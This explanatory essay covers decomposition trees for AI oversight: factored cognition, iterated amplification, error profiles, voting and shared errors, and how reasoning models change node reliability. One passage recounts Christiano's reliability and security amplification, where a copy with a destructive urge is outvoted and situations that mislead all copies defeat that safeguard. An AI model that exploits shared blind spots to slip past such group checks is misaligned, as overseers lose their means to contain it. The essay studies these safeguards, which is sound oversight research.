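# How reasoning models change the errors made at each node of a decomposition tree

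## Decomposition trees and the workers in them

A decomposition tree is a way of answering a hard question by splitting it into easier ones. One worker breaks the question into subquestions. Other workers answer those or split them again, then pass their answers back up the tree until the first worker combines them into a reply. The workers may be people or calls to a language model. AI safety researchers took up the idea in the second half of the 2010s, hoping to get trustworthy answers to questions too large for any one person to judge.

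Suppose someone wants to give a bedroom two coats of paint and asks how many litres to buy. The room measures 4 metres by 3, the walls are 2.5 metres high, the door takes up 2 square metres and the window 3. A tree for the question might look like this, with the answers in brackets:

- How many litres of paint do two coats need? (6)
  - How many square metres of wall are there to paint? (30)
    - What is the total area of the four walls? (35)
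    - What area do the door and the window take up? (5)
  - How many square metres does a litre of this paint cover? (10)

Each of the five questions is a *node*. The top node is the *root*, and the nodes that nobody splits further (the four walls, the door and window, the coverage of the paint) are *leaves*. A *worker* is the person or model call that does the work of one node. Unlike an ordinary to-do list, the tree gives each worker a *restricted context*, which means the worker sees only what that one node contains. For example, the worker who looks up the coverage of the paint does not know how big the room is.

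Suppose the worker assigned the four walls mistakenly reports the floor area, 12. The node above subtracts 5 and passes up 7, and the root orders 1.4 litres. The two workers above have the room's measurements and could catch the mistake, but only by redoing part of the work they handed down.

Ought, a nonprofit research organisation, worked out detailed rules for such trees. In its *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, each human worker has 15 minutes and a workspace that initially contains only a question. To find 351 × 5019, the worker at the root asks for 300 × 5019, then for 50 × 5019, then for the sum of those two products and 5019, and a different person handles each request. When material is too big to hand over, such as a book, workers pass pointers to it and open only the parts they need. With pointers and subquestions, a tree can in principle carry out any computation,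 but whether people who each see so little can find the right one is a much harder question.

### Why oversight researchers wanted small steps

Ought called the general idea *factored cognition*, which means breaking sophisticated reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks. Its project page, *Factored Cognition*, introduces the idea with a thought experiment. In 15 minutes at a computer, you can look up facts, do arithmetic and weigh considerations, but you can't learn an unfamiliar field of physics. If you could also delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, each with 15 minutes and the same ability to delegate, two rounds of delegation could bring in 10,100 assistants. Ought ran several experiments with human workers to find out which problems such a structure could and couldn't solve.

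Decomposition appealed as an approach to safety because it made reasoning easier to supervise. Ought's *Factored Cognition* primer, a later tutorial, contrasts systems whose individual reasoning steps people supervise with systems trained end to end, where people supervise only the final result. Even when nobody can tell whether a long policy analysis is right, somebody may be able to tell whether one small step in it is. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* later provided some support for this with models as workers, reporting that decomposed reasoning explained a model's answers more faithfully than an ordinary chain of reasoning did.

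Trees also had a role in training. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, started from tasks "beyond human scale", such as designing a transit system, which people can neither demonstrate nor grade. Developers who fall back on an easy measure, such as how satisfied users report being, risk training a system to manipulate users into high ratings. The paper's alternative, *iterated amplification*, is a loop:

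1. A person takes a question, poses subquestions to copies of the current model, and combines the replies into an answer.
2. The model trains on the resulting pairs of questions and answers, until it can produce such answers without help.
3. The person repeats the exercise with the improved copies, and can now manage slightly harder questions.

If all goes well, the model ends up approximating a very large team of copies of that person. The experiments covered only five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. On these, the loop taught a model nearly as fast as training on the true answers did. It needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of worked answers. But a hard-coded algorithm replaced the person, and Christiano and colleagues said the results gave no evidence about whether people can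 decompose interesting real tasks. They also acknowledged that solving the pieces of a problem independently can be much less efficient than considering it whole. This inefficiency mattered less in their scheme, because the trained model could abandon the tree and solve the problem its own way.

Christiano had earlier described the idealised limit of such a tree, a person who can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, without end. He posted the idea in January 2016 and again on the forum LessWrong in *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018). One commenter observed that this is a family of schemes, which vary by who the person is and how long each copy has to think. Another asked what ten levels of people could solve if each had one day and ten queries. Christiano guessed that, with pointers allowed, they could get roughly from knowing no calculus to general relativity.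 Although the tree would contain over a billion workers, the commenter doubted this because one day is not enough for a single worker to become fluent even in calculus.

### GPT-3 as a worker

The first language-model workers had much less time to think than people did. Ought's designs gave a person about fifteen minutes per node, enough to try something, notice that it fails and start again. Models of the GPT-3 generation (OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020) answered at once, or after a few lines. A language model writes its output one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and it can do only a fixed amount of computation per token. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Gur-Ari and colleagues (2021) found that such models did well on tasks they could finish in one pass but struggled with multi-step ones, even adding integers. They improved sharply when told to write down the intermediate steps.

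EleutherAI, a research group that works in the open, tested what this meant for decomposition in *A Preliminary Exploration into Factored Cognition with Language Models*, which was online by June 2022. The group gave GPT-3 nested arithmetic problems such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6, where the brackets set the order of operations. A problem's depth was the minimum number of operations that had to be done in sequence. The group put ten solved examples before each problem. In one condition, the examples showed every step, and GPT-3 could write up to 256 tokens of steps. In another, they showed only the problem and answer, and GPT-3 had to answer immediately. A control condition also required an immediate answer but added blank spaces before it, to test whether extra computation helped without written steps.

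| Measure | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, steps written out | 66.35% | 39.45% | 17.20% |
| Accuracy, immediate answer | 15.40% | 4.40% | 1.60% |
| Accuracy, immediate answer with padding | 13.90% | 2.75% | 1.45% |
| Steps that were wrong | 33.78% | 59.28% | 79.61% |
| Malformed responses | 4.50% | 25.75% | 46.25% |

Writing out the steps more than quadrupled accuracy at depth 1 and raised it more than tenfold at depth 3. The blank padding slightly lowered accuracy, so the gain came from having the intermediate results written out.

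Even so, mistakes grew with depth. EleutherAI took this as a sign that the individual steps had become too complex for GPT-3, and the accuracy figures give some support to that view. If GPT-3 had handled each added level as reliably as the first, accuracy would have fallen from 66% to 44% to 29%, but it fell to 39% and then 17%. The share of wrong steps is harder to interpret. EleutherAI noted that a single mistake often carried through to the final answer, and its definition leaves unclear whether a step that correctly processes an already wrong number counts as a new mistake. Some of the decline also came from malformed responses, which rose from under 5% to nearly half and mostly had unbalanced brackets.

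All of this happened inside one model call, with the earlier steps in its context. EleutherAI's other arithmetic test used a tree of separate queries. It defined a series of functions, each in terms of two calls to the previous one, so evaluating the third function takes seven evaluations in all. One query to GPT-3 listed the function calls that a function depended on, and another combined the returned values. Accuracy was 22.0%, 5.7% and 0.9% at depths 1, 2 and 3, compared with 2.8%, 0.6% and 0% when GPT-3 answered immediately.

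I would not rely on those figures, because the example prompts that EleutherAI published contain errors. One works out 4 × 8 + 4 × 11 as 35 + 38 but then gives the correct total, 76. Another lists the wrong calls for the function it is splitting. If GPT-3 saw examples like these, the test understates how well it could have done as a worker.

GPT-3 scored between 20.8% and 22.5% on word problems from MathQA, a multiple-choice dataset with five options, where guessing gives 20%. Including worked solutions in the examples made no real difference. EleutherAI attributed this to noisy data and to the size of the steps, since the solutions often skip steps such as recognising that distance equals speed times time. Splitting a problem helps only if the worker can do the final pieces, and for GPT-3 those pieces had to be very small.

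### Reasoning models and thinking budgets

A *reasoning model* is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. This chain is called its *reasoning trace*.

Step-by-step answers are older than reasoning models. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) popularised telling a model to think step by step, and Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, describes reasoning models as a specialised extension of this technique. A prompted model produces text that resembles the worked solutions it has read, but nobody has trained it to make those steps reach a correct answer. A reasoning model is trained by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts many problems and the training strengthens the kinds of reasoning that scored well. Long traces can emerge without anyone writing them. Lecture slides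 from Stanford (2026) show accuracy and response length rising together while the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero.

OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned during training to recognise and correct its mistakes, try another approach when one was not working, and break tricky steps into simpler ones. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for strong American high-school maths students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, while GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model without such training, solved 12%.

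Two of those learned habits matter for decomposition trees. When GPT-3 made a mistake partway through a problem, it tended to carry the mistake into its answer, but a worker that checks its own work may fix the mistake before anyone else sees it. A worker that breaks hard steps into simpler ones is also decomposing the problem within a single node, whereas the designers of trees had meant to impose that decomposition from outside.

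How much of this a node can do depends on its *thinking budget*, the number of tokens a model may use, or does use, to reason before it answers. Some models take the budget as a plain number. *Extended thinking*, part of the AI company Anthropic's developer documentation, sets a minimum of 1,024 tokens and suggests starting at 16,000 or more for complex tasks. The model may stop well short of this target. Newer models instead take an effort level, from low to maximum, and Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that the model then determines whether to reason on a given request and for how long. OpenAI says a response usually uses between a few hundred and tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. The upper end is around a hundred times the 256 tokens that EleutherAI allowed GPT-3.

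Workers that can only answer without reasoning have largely disappeared among the most capable models. Anthropic's *Thinking* lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 among the models on which developers cannot switch reasoning off, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests for no reasoning. Even so, a node won't necessarily reason at length. At lower effort settings, Anthropic's models may skip reasoning on inputs that look easy, and decomposition trees are designed to produce such inputs. With these two companies' models, the rest of the tree also can't inspect a node's full reasoning, because Anthropic returns at most a summary of the trace and OpenAI hides the raw text.

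The comparison that shaped the early experiments, between a person with fifteen minutes and a model with a few lines of reasoning, no longer describes the workers available. Has the gap in reasoning per node closed, and if so, which errors disappeared with it and which remain? The answer determines how useful a tree still is. When a single call can reason through a whole problem, splitting it is worthwhile only if the errors avoided outweigh the lost context and added expense. What can anyone building a tree out of reasoning models still learn from the results of the human trees that Ought and others built when only people could think for several minutes at a stretch?

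## What an error profile is and how node errors reach the root

A worker's *error profile* is how often it errs, on which questions, in what way, how visibly, and whether other workers err on the same questions. A benchmark score measures only the share of questions a model answers correctly, which is not enough to predict how well a tree of such models will do. If two workers each get 95% of their nodes right, one's trees can succeed 13% of the time and the other's 90%, because the rest of their error profiles differ. Longer reasoning can change each part of the profile separately.

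### The five parts of a profile

In the paint example, one worker has to find the total area of the four walls. The right answer is 35 square metres, the room's perimeter of 14 metres times its height of 2.5 metres.

The *rate* is the share of nodes that the worker gets wrong. This average can hide a strong *dependence on difficulty*. A worker who never fails on rectangular rooms may fail on every attic with a sloping ceiling, and the rate then depends mostly on how many of the rooms are attics.

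Errors also differ in *kind*. A slip is a mistake in carrying out the right method. The worker may instead choose a wrong method, or misread the question and correctly answer a different one. In the paint tree, these do very different amounts of damage:

| Kind of error | What the worker does | Wall area passed up (m²) | Paint ordered (litres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Multiplies 14 by 2.5 | 35 | 6 |
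| Slip | Multiplies 14 by 2.5 and gets it wrong | 34 | 5.8 |
| Wrong method | Counts two of the four walls | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| Misread question | Works out the floor area | 12 | 1.4 |

The kind of error also affects whether a second attempt is likely to help. Retrying may correct a slip in multiplication, but it doesn't change the wording of a badly worded question.

*Visibility* is how easily the parent node can detect an error. A blank reply is obvious, but a reply of 34 looks much like a reply of 35. Engineers call a missing message an *erasure*, and the receiver can at least detect the loss and ask again. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), a theoretical paper on when teams of models help, notes that the most complete reliability theory its authors know of covers only erasures. It leaves out confidently wrong messages, which are the ones a parent is most likely to pass on.

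The root's answer reveals little about how visible errors are to parent nodes. When the answer is right, it may be that no node made an error, or that a parent detected a bad input and repaired it. For this reason, *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) examines the messages inside a system as well as its final answers. It measures how far each agent adopts or corrects the errors it receives, then combines those measurements along the system's structure to predict how vulnerable the whole system is.

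The remaining part of the error profile is *overlap* with other workers' errors. For example, if one worker wrongly reports 12 for the wall area, overlap concerns whether a second worker, asked separately, would also report 12. A *shared error* is a mistake that repeated samples or different workers make on the same question, so asking again does not expose it.

### When every node must be right

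Suppose a tree has n nodes, and the root's answer is right only if all of them are. If each node is right with probability p, independently of the others, the tree succeeds with probability p^n.

The same equation gives the largest tree that a worker can support at a chosen success rate s. If that tree has H nodes, then p^H = s, so H = ln(s)/ln(p). Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derived this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* for the steps in one model's work, and it also applies to the nodes of a tree.

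| Accuracy per node | Success of a 40-node tree | Largest tree that succeeds at least half the time | Largest tree that succeeds at least 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.13 | 13 nodes | 2 nodes |
| 99% | 0.67 | 68 nodes | 10 nodes |
| 99.9% | 0.96 | 692 nodes | 105 nodes |

An improvement from 95% to 99% cuts the error rate to a fifth and lets the tree grow about five times as large, though it looks modest on a benchmark. When p is close to 1, H is roughly proportional to 1/(1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the tree's size. Sinha and colleagues concluded that tests made of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is.

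The formula assumes that p is the same at every node, that errors are independent, and that mistakes go uncorrected. All three assumptions can fail, and the failures don't all shift the result in the same direction.

Constant p is the optimistic case, because if nodes err independently and their average accuracy is fixed, the product of their accuracies is largest when they are all equally reliable. At the other extreme, if a worker always fails at two of the 40 nodes and succeeds at the rest, the tree never succeeds, even though the average accuracy is still 95%.

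Sinha and colleagues called their formula illustrative, and p changed in their experiments. They gave each model a list of words paired with numbers, then named one word per turn and had the model add the matching number to a running total. Accuracy per turn fell as the conversation went on. It fell further when the researchers filled the earlier turns with wrong totals, although this second drop did not occur in Alibaba's Qwen3 models when reasoning was switched on. A tree that starts each node with a fresh context avoids a long history of mistakes, but some of its nodes will still be harder than others.

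When errors are not independent, more trees can succeed at the same node accuracy. For example, two workers might each get 95% of nodes right across many 40-node trees. The careless worker errs at random on one node in twenty. The specialist makes no mistakes in nine trees out of ten, but the tenth covers an unfamiliar subject, and the specialist has only a 50% chance of getting each of its nodes right. The careless worker's trees succeed 13% of the time and the specialist's 90%, because nearly all the specialist's mistakes fall in trees that already contain another mistake.

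If node errors are not independent, the success rate can be higher or lower than p^n. According to Aksu's *Odds Law* (2026), a chain of required steps is at most as reliable as its weakest step, and its failure rate is at most the sum of the steps' failure rates. For 40 nodes at 99%, success can therefore be anywhere from 60% to 99%, compared with 67% if errors are independent. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a pilot study of models that work out value-added tax in five required steps, uses the product of the step accuracies as a baseline. It warns that real accuracy can be higher when errors cluster on the same hard cases, and lower when errors are scattered or work is handed over incorrectly.

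The visibility of errors affects how well a parent can correct them. Suppose a parent checks each answer and requests a new attempt whenever it rejects one. Aksu shows that this check multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is right. The multiplier is the chance of accepting a right answer divided by the chance of accepting a wrong one.

If a worker is right 95% of the time, the odds that its answer is right are 19 to 1. If the parent accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, the odds that an accepted answer is right rise to about 90 to 1. Accuracy per node becomes 98.9%, and a 40-node tree succeeds 64% of the time, compared with 13% without the parent's check. If the wrong answers are more convincing and the parent accepts 80% of them, the tree succeeds only 18% of the time, even though the worker's error rate is the same. This calculation assumes that the parent's misjudgements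 are independent of the worker's mistakes, which is doubtful if the same model does both jobs.

### Voting at each node

Several workers in a tree can also answer the same question, with the final answer chosen by vote. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting at every step to solve a puzzle of more than a million moves. At each step, they kept sampling until one answer led every other by k votes.

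To see how reliable this is, assume that each sample gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer. A sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead contains j wrong votes and j + k right ones, for some j, so its probability is p^(j+k) × (1 − p)^j. Swapping every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins by k, with probability (1 − p)^(j+k) × p^j. The original sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the swapped one, whatever the value of j.

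Every winning sequence has such a mirror image, so this factor gives the odds that the vote as a whole comes out right. Converted into a probability, it is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If a worker is right 90% of the time, one answer per node gives odds of 9 to 1 that the node is right, and a 40-node tree succeeds 1.5% of the time. If each node instead samples until one answer leads by k = 3 votes, the odds become 9³, or 729 to 1. Each node is then right with probability 0.9986, and the whole tree with probability 0.95. A vote takes 3.7 samples on average, so the tree needs about 150 calls instead of 40.

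Assuming a single wrong alternative is pessimistic in one respect, because the right answer can win with less than half the votes when wrong answers scatter. If every wrong answer is the same, voting reduces accuracy when the worker is right less than half the time. With k = 3, a worker who is right 40% of the time produces a vote that is right 23% of the time.

Voting also reverses the ranking of the two workers who were both right 95% of the time, so the choice between them depends on whether the tree uses voting. With k = 3, the careless worker's trees go from 13% success to 99.4%. The specialist's trees stay at 90%, because when answers are split evenly between the right one and a single wrong one, the majority is still right only half the time.

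### What shared errors do to a vote

So far, we have treated samples as independent. Suppose instead that all samples share 2 of the 90% worker's 10 percentage points of error. On 2% of nodes, every sample gives the same wrong answer, and voting cannot correct it. On the other 98%, samples err independently at a rate of 8/98, or about 8.2%, and a vote with k = 3 is right 99.93% of the time. Overall accuracy per node is 0.98 × 0.9993, or about 0.979, and 40 such nodes all succeed with probability 0.43.

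| Workers right 90% of the time | Accuracy per node | Success of a 40-node tree |
|---|---|---|
| One answer per node | 0.900 | 0.015 |
| Vote with k = 3, no shared errors | 0.9986 | 0.95 |
| Vote with k = 3, 2 of 10 points shared | 0.979 | 0.43 |
| Vote with unlimited k, 2 of 10 points shared | 0.980 | 0.45 |

Adding more votes barely helps. The tree gets back to 0.95 only if shared errors fall from 2% of nodes to less than 0.13%.

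Shared errors are also hard for a parent to detect. When every sample makes the same mistake, the vote ends three to nil, the fastest result possible. If errors were independent, a three-nil result would be wrong about 0.14% of the time. If 2 percentage points of the error rate are shared, it is wrong about 2.6% of the time. A parent that uses agreement to measure confidence will therefore greatly overestimate the reliability of these answers.

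This example is an extreme case of a model in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026), in which a hidden condition sometimes raises the error rate of all nine workers at once, though not necessarily to 100%. Aksu shows that a shared cause limits how far voting can reduce error only when it makes the group worse than chance. If workers are still right 60% of the time when the condition is present, voting until one answer leads by 15 votes reduces the error to 0.2% and takes about 75 samples.

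Actual models fall between these cases. On one move of the puzzle that Meyerson and colleagues studied, some samples mistook the bottom disc of a stack for the top one, and the right move needed 18 rounds of voting to win. Errors can overlap much more than this. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models provided about as much information as two independent votes.

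The correlation coefficient ρ measures how much workers' errors overlap. It is 0 when workers err independently and 1 when they always succeed and fail together. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives how much the share of correct votes varies from question to question as more workers vote. The variance shrinks towards zero if the workers are independent, but levels off at ρ times the variance of a single vote if they are correlated. At ρ = 0.2, even an unlimited panel has as much variance as a panel of five independent workers.

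### Whether a deep tree strengthens or loses a weak signal

A model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) limits how many votes a single node can read, so a larger panel has to pass its votes up through layers. In *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, Liu, Kong and Pei (2026) studied how accuracy changes as the votes move up.

In their main model, every leaf votes on the same yes-or-no question, and each node above passes on the majority of the votes it receives. Unlike a decomposition tree, this voting tree gives each node redundant inputs. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out that in circuits built from unreliable parts, the inputs to each part are redundant copies, so extra inputs correct errors. In the paint tree, the wall area and the window area are different quantities, and a mistake in either one spoils the result.

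Three quantities determine the outcome in Liu and colleagues' model:

- *Fan-in*, b, is the number of votes that each node combines. Larger majorities correct more errors.
- *Fidelity*, γ, is how well messages survive the trip to the next node. If a fraction ε of votes arrive reversed, γ = 1 − 2ε.
- *Shared-error correlation*, ρ, is the chance that all the votes arriving at a node are copies of one vote. Otherwise they are independent.

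The model measures a vote's *signal* as its distance above chance, on a scale where 0 means 50% accuracy and 1 means 100%. When the signal is weak, a majority of b independent votes multiplies it by a factor g, which is 1.5 for three votes and 1.875 for five. Copied votes leave the signal as it was, and poor messages shrink it by γ. One layer of the tree therefore multiplies a weak signal by

α = γ × (ρ + (1 − ρ) × g).

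If α is 1 or less, the signal fades with every layer, and the answer at the root of a very deep tree ends up no better than a guess. If α is greater than 1, the signal grows until it levels off, because a majority vote cannot improve much on votes that are already good, while messages still lose information at every layer.

Liu and colleagues tested this in a simulation with b = 5 and γ = 0.6, meaning that one message in five arrives reversed. The leaves were right 52.5% of the time. Across 50,000 runs for each setting, results closely matched the formula, and the switch from growth to collapse became sharper in deeper trees. With these values, collapse begins at a correlation of about 0.24. The ceilings below follow from the same equations:

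| Correlation ρ | Multiplier α | Accuracy that a very deep tree approaches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.125 | 85% |
| 0.1 | 1.07 | 78% |
| 0.2 | 1.02 | 65% |
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 50% |

As they get deeper, all trees in the same row of the table approach the same accuracy, regardless of how accurate their leaves are. Accuracy rises when the leaves start at 52.5% but falls when they start at 90%. Strong workers, such as reasoning models, can therefore lose more accuracy in a deep tree with poor communication. The loss is small when messages are reliable. If one message in a hundred arrives reversed and ρ is 0.2, the limit is 99.7%.

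Even a tree that strengthens its signal may be a poor use of computing power, since a single worker could use the same amount to think for longer. In the growth phase, the signal rises as a power of the number of leaves, with exponent log(α)/log(b). Liu and colleagues compare this with the exponent at which a single worker's signal rises with computing power. The tree can gain on the single worker only if its exponent is larger. They prove that the exponent for a tree of majority votes can never exceed 1/2. At 1/2, four times as many leaves would double the signal. In the simulated tree with no correlation, the exponent is only 0.07, so ten times as many leaves would raise the signal by about 18%.

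The model underestimates the effect of shared errors because it assumes that whether incoming votes are copies is determined independently at each node, so other groups can still outvote a group of workers that all make the same error. With perfect messages, the model's trees approach 100% accuracy at any correlation below 1. But if all the leaves use the same language model and 2% of questions mislead them all, the root will be wrong on those 2% however deep the tree is. Liu and colleagues present the theory as a guide to which constraint matters most, not as a source of precise predictions, and their simulation used artificial votes instead of language models.

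### Christiano's reliability amplification

Christiano raised a related problem in 2016. Splitting a task among many agents makes the group more capable but also gives it more chances to fail. His proposed remedy, *reliability amplification*, combines several copies of an agent that usually behaves well into a group that does so more dependably.

His basic scheme uses three agents. They discuss a decision, each proposes an action, and each then approves any number of the proposals. The group picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals. If each agent has a small chance ε of being bad, the chance that at least two of the three are bad is about 3ε², or 0.03% when ε is 1%.

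The harder case is one bad agent among three. The two good agents outvote it if they can recognise good proposals. Otherwise, the group does no better than choosing at random, and its failure rate goes back to ε.

Agents have more trouble agreeing when a question has many acceptable answers. Christiano imagined 99 good answers and one bad one, with agents choosing among them at random. If the agents that chose good answers can't agree with one another, voting can't single out the bad answer, and the failure rate stays at 1%. The voting formulas above assume that right answers match, so they avoid this problem.

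Christiano's hope was that the two processes would balance out. Splitting a task multiplies a small failure rate by some constant, whereas a good vote roughly squares it, and for small enough numbers squaring wins. Take a 40-node tree with three votes per node, and suppose that good answers always agree:

- Workers who fail 0.5% of the time give a tree that fails 0.3% of the time. The tree is more reliable than its workers, and trees built out of such trees would be more reliable still.
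- Workers who fail 1% of the time give a tree that fails 1.2% of the time, and each further level makes matters worse.

The threshold is a failure rate of about 0.8%. Liu and colleagues' model also has a threshold between growth and collapse, but this one applies to a tree that actually splits the task and in which every node must be right. Better workers could move a tree across the threshold without any change to its design.

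The calculation again depends on failures being independent. In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines that on one day in a million he feels an irresistible urge to destroy the world. A large group of copies of him is very unlikely to have two members in that state at once, so the others can contain the damage. He distinguishes these chance lapses from failures caused by the situation, a problem he calls *security amplification*. Adding copies offers little protection against such failures, because a situation that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others.

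## How many dependent steps one node can now carry out

Depth can mean how many tokens a worker writes, how many dependent steps it completes (each needing the result of the one before), or how hard it is to find an idea it needs. The time a person would need combines all three. Token count is a poor guide to the number of dependent steps or the difficulty of the idea. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) mentions that runs of the Vending-Bench benchmark exceed 20 million tokens although the decisions in them are simple. It also notes that repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty, so a long record is often a sign of error. Dependent steps are easier to interpret because a researcher can fix their number in advance and see where the worker goes wrong.

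### Adding up two thousand numbers in one turn

Sinha and colleagues designed their running-total experiments to test execution, or carrying out a plan, separately from choosing the plan. The prompt supplied 100 words, each with a number between −99 and 99, and the order in which to add the numbers.

With one word per turn and no written reasoning, all but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by the fifteenth turn.

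A second experiment is closer to the work of a node. The researchers gave the model a whole batch of words in one turn, asked for the total, and searched for the largest batch that it could add correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 failed beyond about six words. DeepSeek's R1, the reasoning version of V3, managed more than 100. The figures for the other reasoning models date from September 2025:

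| Model | Steps in one turn, at 80% success | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| Large models, no written reasoning | about 6 at most | 1 in 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |

The last column comes from applying the earlier formula for H in reverse. It counts only the mistakes that reach the final total, since a reasoning model may notice and correct a slip before then. The step counts are approximate because each frontier model attempted only 20 to 50 sequences. All of these models now have successors.

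A theoretical explanation for the limit of six steps without writing is that a model does a fixed amount of computation per token. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) concludes from this that a model answering in one pass can do no better than guessing on the most strictly serial tasks, and that no training method can compress the reasoning for a serial task into a few tokens. Filler tokens don't help either, which is consistent with EleutherAI's finding that blank padding did not help GPT-3.

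### How far the count depends on the task

GPT-5's figure of 2,176 steps is for addition and does not necessarily hold for other tasks. Addition is relatively easy because the order doesn't matter and a network could in principle add many numbers in parallel. Sinha and colleagues acknowledged that a future model might learn to do this in one pass, which would make the test useless as a measure of sequential work. They therefore also tested the models on a chain of 2 × 2 matrix multiplications, which probably has no such shortcut. The models could not multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but they did much better with it.

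Counts are much lower on other tasks. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) measured how far models could track a changing state and found limits of 27 steps for Claude Opus 4.5, 29 for OpenAI's o3 and 31 for the smaller o3-mini. The two OpenAI figures are lower bounds because those models ran at medium effort.

Newer models still do worse on richer tasks as the sequence of steps gets longer. In *ExeWorldBench* (October 2026), models write code for 3D scenes in which one event must physically cause the next. On sequences of 13 stages, GPT-6 Astra scored roughly a fifth of what it scored on short ones, as did Claude Fable 5.1 running in the coding tool Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra held up far better in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex CLI, so the number of steps a model can carry out also depends on the software around it. Each of these stages takes much more work than adding a two-digit number, so the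 13 and the 2,176 are not directly comparable.

Pai and Xian (2026) ran the strictest test of exact sequential work in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*. They had a model compute MD5, a standard algorithm that turns a text into a 128-bit fingerprint by scrambling four numbers over 64 rounds. A single wrong bit ruins the result. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI that uses only about 5.5 billion of its parameters for each token. The model called a tool for each arithmetic step, but it had to carry the four numbers from one call to the next across 196 calls.

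Of the 34 runs that produced a fingerprint, 21 were exactly right. If errors were independent, that success rate would require 99.75% accuracy per call. Another 71 runs produced no fingerprint, although some were development runs that the researchers aborted. Counting all 71 as failures lowers the success rate from 62% to 20%. A fairly small reasoning model can carry exact values through nearly 200 dependent steps, but not reliably enough for a parent node to count on it.

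### Self-conditioning

Accuracy per turn fell in the running-total experiments partly because a model becomes more likely to make mistakes after seeing its own earlier mistakes, an effect called *self-conditioning*.

To separate self-conditioning from the effect of a long context, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier totals were wrong. They then checked whether the model correctly updated the latest total at turn 100, even if that total was wrong. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect when the whole history was correct. When it contained errors, even these models became less accurate, and their accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Larger models had therefore largely overcome the long-context problem but not self-conditioning. A plausible reason is that a language model learns to continue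 a text in the most likely way, and after a string of wrong totals, another wrong total is likely.

With Qwen3's thinking mode on, accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Merely prompting Google's Gemma3 models to work step by step did not achieve this. The paper offers two possible explanations:

- Reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting the task right, which may weaken its tendency to continue whatever pattern it sees.
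- The software deletes the reasoning trace after each turn, so the model thinks about each new turn afresh. The traces that the researchers inspected did not refer back to earlier answers.

Some evidence favours the second. Models without reasoning were more accurate when given only the most recent turns. This works here because the latest total contains everything the next step needs. Telling models to recheck their whole history worked less well. The Gemma3 models improved at first but then ran out of context, and the Qwen3 reasoning models made new arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

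The MD5 runs seem to show the opposite. When Pai and Xian deleted the earlier reasoning, success collapsed. Putting the same words into the model's ordinary messages didn't restore it, and runs usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls. Since the words were still there, lost information can't fully explain the failures. gpt-oss-120b apparently needs its earlier reasoning to be in the channel reserved for it. Whether deleting old traces helps may therefore depend on the task, since it can remove working memory a worker needs as well as protect it from its earlier mistakes.

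Reasoning also doesn't protect a model from every kind of earlier error. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave reasoning models a wrong draft solution to the problem in front of them and told them to verify it before solving the problem themselves. On ten of the harder problems from the 2024 AIME, accuracy changed as follows:

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
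| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 88% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65% | 41% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 52% | 18% |

Even GPT-5, one of the strongest models, fell from 88% to 82% on problems from the following year's exam. The loss for Qwen3-32B is more surprising because thinking had removed self-conditioning in the same model family. The difference is probably that a wrong draft contains an approach to the current problem that the model can follow, while a wrong total from ten turns ago is irrelevant to the next addition. On a number puzzle, models' new solutions were structured like the wrong drafts, and accuracy still dropped on most tasks when the models were explicitly told in the prompt that the draft was wrong.

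This affects how a parent node should respond when it rejects an answer. If it returns the failed attempt and asks for a revision, the next attempt may repeat the mistake. gpt-oss-20b became less accurate over repeated revisions, while a majority vote over independent attempts became more accurate. The harm also tends to grow with the number of earlier mistakes. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports drops of 10–42% after one mistake and 24–62% after five.

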